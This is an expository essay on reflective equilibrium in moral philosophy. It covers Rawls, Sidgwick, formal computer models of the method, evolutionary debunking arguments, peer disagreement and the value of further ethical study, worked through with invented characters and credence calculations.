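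Attempts to derive ethics from rational choice or agency were supposed to make appeals to human judgement unnecessary. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* starts from the claim that no one can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to rely on human judgement. The difficulty is deciding which judgements to use and what to do when they conflict.

### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

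In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked how anyone could justify the rules of logic. He answered that we drop a rule if it allows an inference we can't accept, and we drop an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up. Rawls later brought this idea into ethics to justify his theory of justice (Beisbart and Brun 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). He called the result reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting her particular judgements and general principles until they support each other. Rawls had advocated essentially the same method before he gave it that name (Cath 2016, *Reflective Equilibrium*).

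Rawls wanted people to start from their considered judgements rather than from every moral opinion they happened to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a considered judgement as one that a person makes when she has the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. Ruth should therefore leave out opinions she formed while she was frightened, misinformed or likely to benefit from the answer.

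Rawls also let people discard judgements they felt unsure about, but this step is more doubtful. Someone with far-right convictions may feel a faint attraction to equality and liberty. If he discards his hesitant judgements, he loses the ones most likely to improve his views.

In a narrow equilibrium, a person looks for principles that fit the judgements she started with and changes only a few that stand out. Rawls described this form but preferred a wide one, which Norman Daniels developed further. To reach a wide equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics, such as those about psychology or personal identity. She may end up rejecting convictions she thought were beyond question. As Rawls acknowledged, nobody could consider every principle and argument, so people can only get closer to a wide equilibrium.

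### A surgeon with five dying patients

A surgeon on Anna's ward has five patients who will die without transplants. A healthy woman has come in for a check-up, and her organs would save all five. The surgeon could kill her painlessly and nobody would find out. Anna is sure that it would be wrong to do this, but her utilitarian principle implies that he must, assuming all six would have equally good lives.

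Anna might deny the conflict by pointing out that people would avoid hospitals if surgeons behaved like this. That is a good reason not to adopt such a policy, but in this case nobody will find out. And the main objection to killing the woman is surely not that it might frighten other patients. So Anna still has to revise something.

- She can give up the judgement and accept that the surgeon should kill the woman. Her principle stays simple, but she loses one of the moral beliefs she was most sure of. She will probably lose others too, such as the belief that a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
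- She can add an exception, so that people should maximise welfare except by killing the innocent. This saves the judgement, but so far the exception only repeats it. It also forbids a bystander to divert a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one, which most people think is permissible. She would need a further exception for that case, and a reason for it.
- She can apply her principle to rules instead of acts. An act would be right if it followed the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most welfare, and these would hardly let surgeons kill their patients. This explains the judgement instead of repeating it. But Anna must now say why someone who cares about welfare should follow a rule when secretly breaking it would produce more.

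If Anna only wanted a narrow equilibrium, she could add the exception and stop. To reach a wide one, she would look for deeper support, such as the theory that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Daniels required this support to be independent. If Anna accepts the theory only because of what she thinks about the surgeon, it adds nothing to her case for the exception. The theory would strengthen her case if she would have accepted it without thinking about surgeons, perhaps because of her views about what people owe to strangers.

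Writers on reflective equilibrium usually discuss whether to accept or reject a claim, whereas the rules for moral uncertainty need credences. One can get from one to the other with some probability theory. Suppose that before noticing the conflict, Anna had 80% credence in her principle and 95% in her judgement about the surgeon, and treated them as unrelated. She then gave a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 to both being true, which she now sees is impossible. These possibilities remain:

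- The principle is true and the judgement false: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04
- The principle is false and the judgement true: 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19
- Both are false: 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

They add up to 0.24, so she should divide each by 0.24. Her credence in the principle falls to about 17%, while her credence in the judgement falls only to 79%. If she had started out surer of the principle than of the judgement, she would still be surer of the principle after the revision. She can also divide her credence among the three revisions instead of picking one, and use those credences in her next decision.

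### Principles that seem evident in themselves

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian philosopher of the nineteenth century, put less trust in judgements about cases. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he looked for general principles that anyone who understood them would see to be true. Many claims seem evident only because people have heard them often, so he proposed four tests:

- The terms of the principle must be clear and precise.
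- It must still seem evident after careful reflection, in which one separates it from mere habit, strong feeling and the opinions of authorities.
- It must be consistent with the other principles one accepts as evident.
- Other competent judges must not deny it. If someone does, and I have no more reason to suspect a mistake in her mind than in mine, I should be less confident.

Ruth's principle that lying is always wrong does poorly. It isn't clear whether a misleading silence counts as a lie. The principle also conflicts with others that seem just as evident, such as the duty to protect people from pointless suffering, and Anna denies it. Sidgwick observed that most people would lie to an invalid to spare him a dangerous shock, so he doubted that common sense contains an absolute rule against lying.

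Sidgwick thought that a few abstract principles did better. One is that, from an impartial point of view, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's, and this became the basis of his utilitarianism. But he also found it evident that a person has reason to pursue her own good, and he could not show that she should sacrifice it when it conflicts with the general good, so he never refuted Edgar, the egoist. If the impartial principle is supposed to support utilitarianism, it also has trouble with the last test, because many careful people deny that the surgeon should kill the woman.

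The tests are more useful for lowering credences than for raising them. A principle that fails one deserves less confidence, but hardly any interesting principle passes all four. Someone seeking a wide equilibrium can also use them, as long as she doesn't decide in advance that abstract principles always override judgements about cases. Anna's calculation gave no special status to either principles or judgements about cases.

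### A computer model of the process

Critics have long complained that "equilibrium" and "support" are metaphors. In reply, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a model that a computer can run. It contains a fixed list of sentences and a record of which sentences imply which others. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a small set of sentences that she uses as principles. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory three scores:

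- *Account* measures how well the theory matches the commitments. The score falls when a commitment contradicts the theory or doesn't follow from it, and when the theory implies something the person hasn't accepted.
- *Systematicity* is higher when the theory has few principles and many consequences.
- *Faithfulness* falls when the person drops or denies commitments she started with. Adding new ones costs nothing.

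The overall score is a weighted average. The program first picks the theory with the best overall score given the current commitments. It then picks the commitments with the best overall score given that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Since the overall score never falls and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, the process always ends.

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) illustrates the model with cases much like the surgeon's. He weights account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10.

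| Sentence | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages | Accepted | Accepted |
| A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five | Accepted | Rejected |
| A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five | Accepted | Accepted |
| One must let five people die if saving them requires killing one | No view | Accepted |

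The last sentence becomes the theory. It settles all the other cases but contradicts the judgement about diverting the trolley. Because faithfulness has so little weight, the program drops that judgement to get a perfect match.

Many people would instead reject the principle, because they are surer that the bystander may divert the trolley. The model can't represent this, since it treats all commitments as equally firm. Beisbart and colleagues left out differences in strength to keep the model simple, and say these would be easy to add. The model also describes a narrow equilibrium, unless one builds background theories into its record of which claims imply which.

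In one set of simulations, Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points. It reached the highest possible overall score in 95% of them. In three-quarters of those runs, the final theory implied all the final commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium. These results show that one can state the method precisely and consistently, but not that it leads to true beliefs, because the model contains no moral truth for the beliefs to match.

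The model also clarifies an old dispute about whether the method is too conservative. The answer depends on the weight given to faithfulness, which the informal descriptions never specified. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) later compared four versions of the model over a wide range of settings. They declined to draw any general conclusion about how well the versions perform because the results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences.

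### Whether different starting points lead to the same view

If everyone who used the method arrived at the same ethical theory, Ruth would have a good reason to trust it. Freivogel tested whether different starting points lead to the same result, using 13,000 randomly generated networks of arguments with two random starting points each. In 2,444 of these pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium. The two equilibria were the same in 648 of those pairs, or about 27%.

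He also looked for weaker kinds of agreement. Two sets of commitments are compatible if a person could accept both without contradiction. Among pairs in which both sides reached a full equilibrium, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. In another test, he ran the process on 30 networks from all 2,186 possible starting points in each. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them. So the method rules out many sets of commitments. However, in every network, each sentence was accepted in some full equilibrium and rejected in another.

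Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) reports less encouraging results from a different model. Ten simulated people consider cases one at a time, as philosophers often do with thought experiments. Each person's rule consists of a typical case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the typical case or change the limit.

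When the ten simulated people started with different rules, they ended with almost ten different equilibria. Even when they started with the same rule, they diverged, and having more intuitions increased the divergence because each conflict was another chance to revise the rule differently. They converged well only if they also considered the cases in the same order, agreed on which features mattered most, had intuitions about the same proportion of cases and resolved conflicts in the same way. They never talked to each other, though, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement largely through discussion.

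The two models differ partly because the people in Freivogel's model prefer simple theories with many consequences, which leaves fewer theories to choose from. He thinks this preference explains why agreement increases. But if Ruth and Anna agree only because they both like simple theories, their agreement is weak evidence that the theory is true. And if they reach incompatible equilibria, the method has led at least one of them to a false view, assuming there is a moral truth. Ruth therefore shouldn't become 95% confident in her view just because her beliefs fit together.

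### Bad judgements that survive reflection

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who calmly judges that killing people at random is morally required. He may be well informed, confident and free of selfish motives, so his judgement counts as considered. If his other beliefs fit it, he can reach an equilibrium and still believe that random killing is required. Malcolm could reach an equilibrium without much reflection, by judging in each case that his neighbour's misery is good and adopting the principle that other people should be as badly off as possible.

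One remedy is to start only from judgements that a person has good reason to hold. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject this, because deciding what counts as a good reason is part of what the reflection is for. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that people can reach reasonable commitments without a strong filter on their initial judgements. Another defence compares Malcolm with a scientist who will not give up creationism whatever his experiments show. The scientist's conclusions are unreasonable, but we don't blame the experimental method for them.

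The comparison is only partly reassuring, because scientists can show the creationist fossils, whereas we can offer Malcolm only more moral judgements, which he rejects. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, accepts that a person can search for equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in the principles she reaches. Beisbart and Brun defend a version of reflective equilibrium that aims at understanding a subject and doesn't base justification on coherence alone. On both views, the starting points need some credibility of their own.

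If a theory implies a judgement, the theory can't be more probable than the judgement. Suppose Ruth's view implies that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, and she is only 30% confident that this judgement is right. That one implication should keep her credence in the view at or below 30%, however well the view fits everything else she believes.

### Judgements with an evolutionary explanation

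People are much more willing to divert a trolley than to push a man in front of it. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues reported that more personal cases, like pushing the man, activate brain areas associated with emotion more strongly. Peter Singer argues that evolution explains the difference. For most of human history people could kill one another only at close range, so we inherited a strong reaction against pushing and hitting but none against operating switches. He thinks we should not rely on this reaction, because how long a way of killing has existed makes no moral difference.

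Suppose that without an intuition about the case, Anna would have 50% credence that it is wrong for the surgeon to kill the woman, and that trusting her intuition raises this to 80%. If she became certain that she would have had the intuition whether or not it was true, it would no longer be evidence. Her credence should then return to 50% but go no lower, because the argument removes support for the judgement without showing that it is false. If she thinks there is an even chance that this explanation is right, her credence should be 65%, halfway between the two.

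Anna can also test Singer's explanation on other cases. A judge who frames an innocent person may only have to sign a document, yet many people condemn this as firmly as pushing someone off a bridge. So an ancient aversion to violence at close range can't fully explain why they object to sacrificing one person for five, though it may explain why they find the bridge case more horrifying.

Sharon Street makes a much broader argument. Natural selection has shaped our values in general, including our care for our children and our belief that pain is bad. Philosophers who think that moral truths are independent of our attitudes have to explain how selection relates to those truths. If there is no relation, our values could be correct only by an extraordinary coincidence. The claim that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks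 it is a poor one, because it is simpler to say that people who cared for their children left more descendants.

Street concludes that values depend on our attitudes, not that nothing is valuable. Her argument is difficult to answer, but it doesn't help Anna against Ruth, because it applies to the belief that suffering is bad as much as to the belief that lying is wrong. If Ruth discounts the evidence for both theories equally, she should move towards the credences she would have without any intuitions, whatever those are. Singer's narrower argument can favour one theory, but only if the principles he keeps don't have origins as suspect as those of the intuitions he rejects. Some philosophers have tried to show why our intuitions are trustworthy. In *Should Moral Intuitionism Go Social?*, Backes, Eklund and Michaelson raise several worries about one recent attempt, which appeals to the social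 side of how we form moral intuitions.

Some distortions, such as order effects, are easier to deal with. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral cases affected their judgements, and that neither expertise nor time to reflect reduced the effect. Anna can consider the bridge case before the switch case on one day and after it on another, and put less weight on any judgement that changes.

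A defender of wide equilibrium can accept all this, since psychology is one of the background theories a person is supposed to consider. Singer complains that a method that can absorb every criticism is close to empty. *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015) similarly argues that it neither explains how moral knowledge is possible nor settles disputes about method. Scanlon replies that the method does exclude something, because it doesn't let anyone declare a class of judgements justified, or worthless, before the reflection begins. Sidgwick's preference for abstract principles may violate this restriction, but the restriction doesn't help Anna decide how much an evolutionary explanation should count.

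### Disagreement between careful people

Ruth knows that Anna is as intelligent and well informed as she is and has thought about lying for just as long. If Ruth would have said beforehand that they were equally likely to be right in a disagreement, and one of their theories must be true, then it seems she should have 50% credence in each once she learns that they disagree. She can't treat the disagreement itself as proof that Anna has reasoned badly. She would need separate evidence, for example that Anna was exhausted or had misunderstood the case.

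Some philosophers reject this conclusion because, if Ruth's arguments really are better, she would be throwing away good evidence by moving to 50%. This is a fair objection to ignoring the arguments altogether. But Anna's arguments seem better to Anna, so Ruth has to allow that her own judgment of them may be mistaken.

Larger groups can provide more evidence. Suppose Ruth has 60% credence in her own view, then learns that most moral philosophers agree with Anna that it is sometimes right to lie. She believes the majority is right about such questions 75% of the time. The probability that Ruth's view is true and the majority is wrong is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the probability that Anna's view is true and the majority is right is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Ruth's credence in her view should therefore fall to 0.15 / 0.45, or one-third.

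That figure depends on an estimate of reliability that no one can check against known answers. The number of philosophers also matters only to the extent that they reached their opinions independently. If they all read the same famous article as students, a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than its author did. And most philosophers could reject Ruth's absolute rule without supporting utilitarianism. If she also takes a less strict view of lying seriously, most of the credence she withdraws from the rule might go to that view.

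Scanlon suggests examining where the disagreement began. Anna and Ruth may have started with different judgements, considered different principles or resolved an early conflict differently. At each of these points, Ruth can ask whether she still prefers her own choice. If she finds that she dismissed a case that Anna took seriously, she can reconsider it. If both paths still seem reasonable, Scanlon thinks that both views may be justified. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes the method as going back and forth between commitments and theories, which two people can do together.

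### What a better answer would be worth

Reflection takes time that Ruth could spend on other things. MacAskill and colleagues propose to value reflection the way decision theorists value ordinary information, by how much it would improve one's choices. Suppose Ruth can either tell the truth (option A) or tell a kind lie (option B). The scores in the table are on a common scale.

| | Ruth's view is true (60%) | Anna's view is true (40%) | Expected choice-worthiness |
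|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 8 |

If she has to decide now, her best option is B, which is worth 8. If she could first find out which view was true, she would choose A in one case and B in the other, and could expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. Finding out is therefore worth up to 14 − 8 = 6. If finding out would mean giving up more than that, she should just choose B.

No book will make her certain, though. Suppose a careful study of the arguments has an 80% chance of pointing to the true view, whichever it is. If she follows the result, she can expect 0.8 × 14 = 11.2, which is 3.2 more than the 8 she can expect from B, so the study is worth 3.2. If the chance were below about 57%, she could expect less than 8 from following the result. She would then choose B whatever she read, and the study would be worthless for this decision.

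She has no time to read moral philosophy while her patient is dying. But if she expects to face fifty similar choices during her career, each with the same stakes, settling the question early is worth fifty times as much as settling it for one choice.

When large sums of money are at stake, the value of further ethical research can be surprisingly high. MacAskill and colleagues imagine the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. Malaria nets would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, while a campaign against battery cages would improve the lives of 380 million hens. She has 99% credence that improving the hens' lives has no value, and 1% credence that each hen's improvement is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. In the second case, the campaign would be worth 3.8 million years. Its expected value is therefore 38,000 years, less than that of the nets, so she should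 buy the nets.

Learning the truth has a 1% chance of making her switch and gain 3.7 million years, so the expected gain is 37,000 years. Since nets provide a year for $100, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to find out. MacAskill and colleagues then suppose that she can only look up which view the philosophical arguments support. If the arguments support the correct view 90% of the time, finding that they support the view that hens matter would raise her credence in it from 1% to 8.3%, enough to change the grant. This information would be worth about $2.3 million. At 75% reliability it would be worth about $300,000, and at 70% it would be worth nothing, because she would buy the nets whatever she found.

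MacAskill and colleagues also describe a student choosing between a legal career that would help her family and charity work that would save strangers. With their invented numbers, she should be willing to study ethics for over sixteen years of a forty-year career if this would make her certain how to weigh the two. They don't recommend doing this, since she might learn most of what she needs in a few years and might never become certain. As a rough guide, they suggest asking how likely a period of study is to change one's mind for good reasons, and how much better one's choice would then be.

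These calculations assume that people will act on what they learn. Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) argues that even if there are moral facts and we know many of them, knowing what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do. Ruth would change her behaviour if she became convinced that Anna was right, but Edgar might become convinced and go on holiday anyway. In that case, learning the truth about ethics would have no value for his decision.
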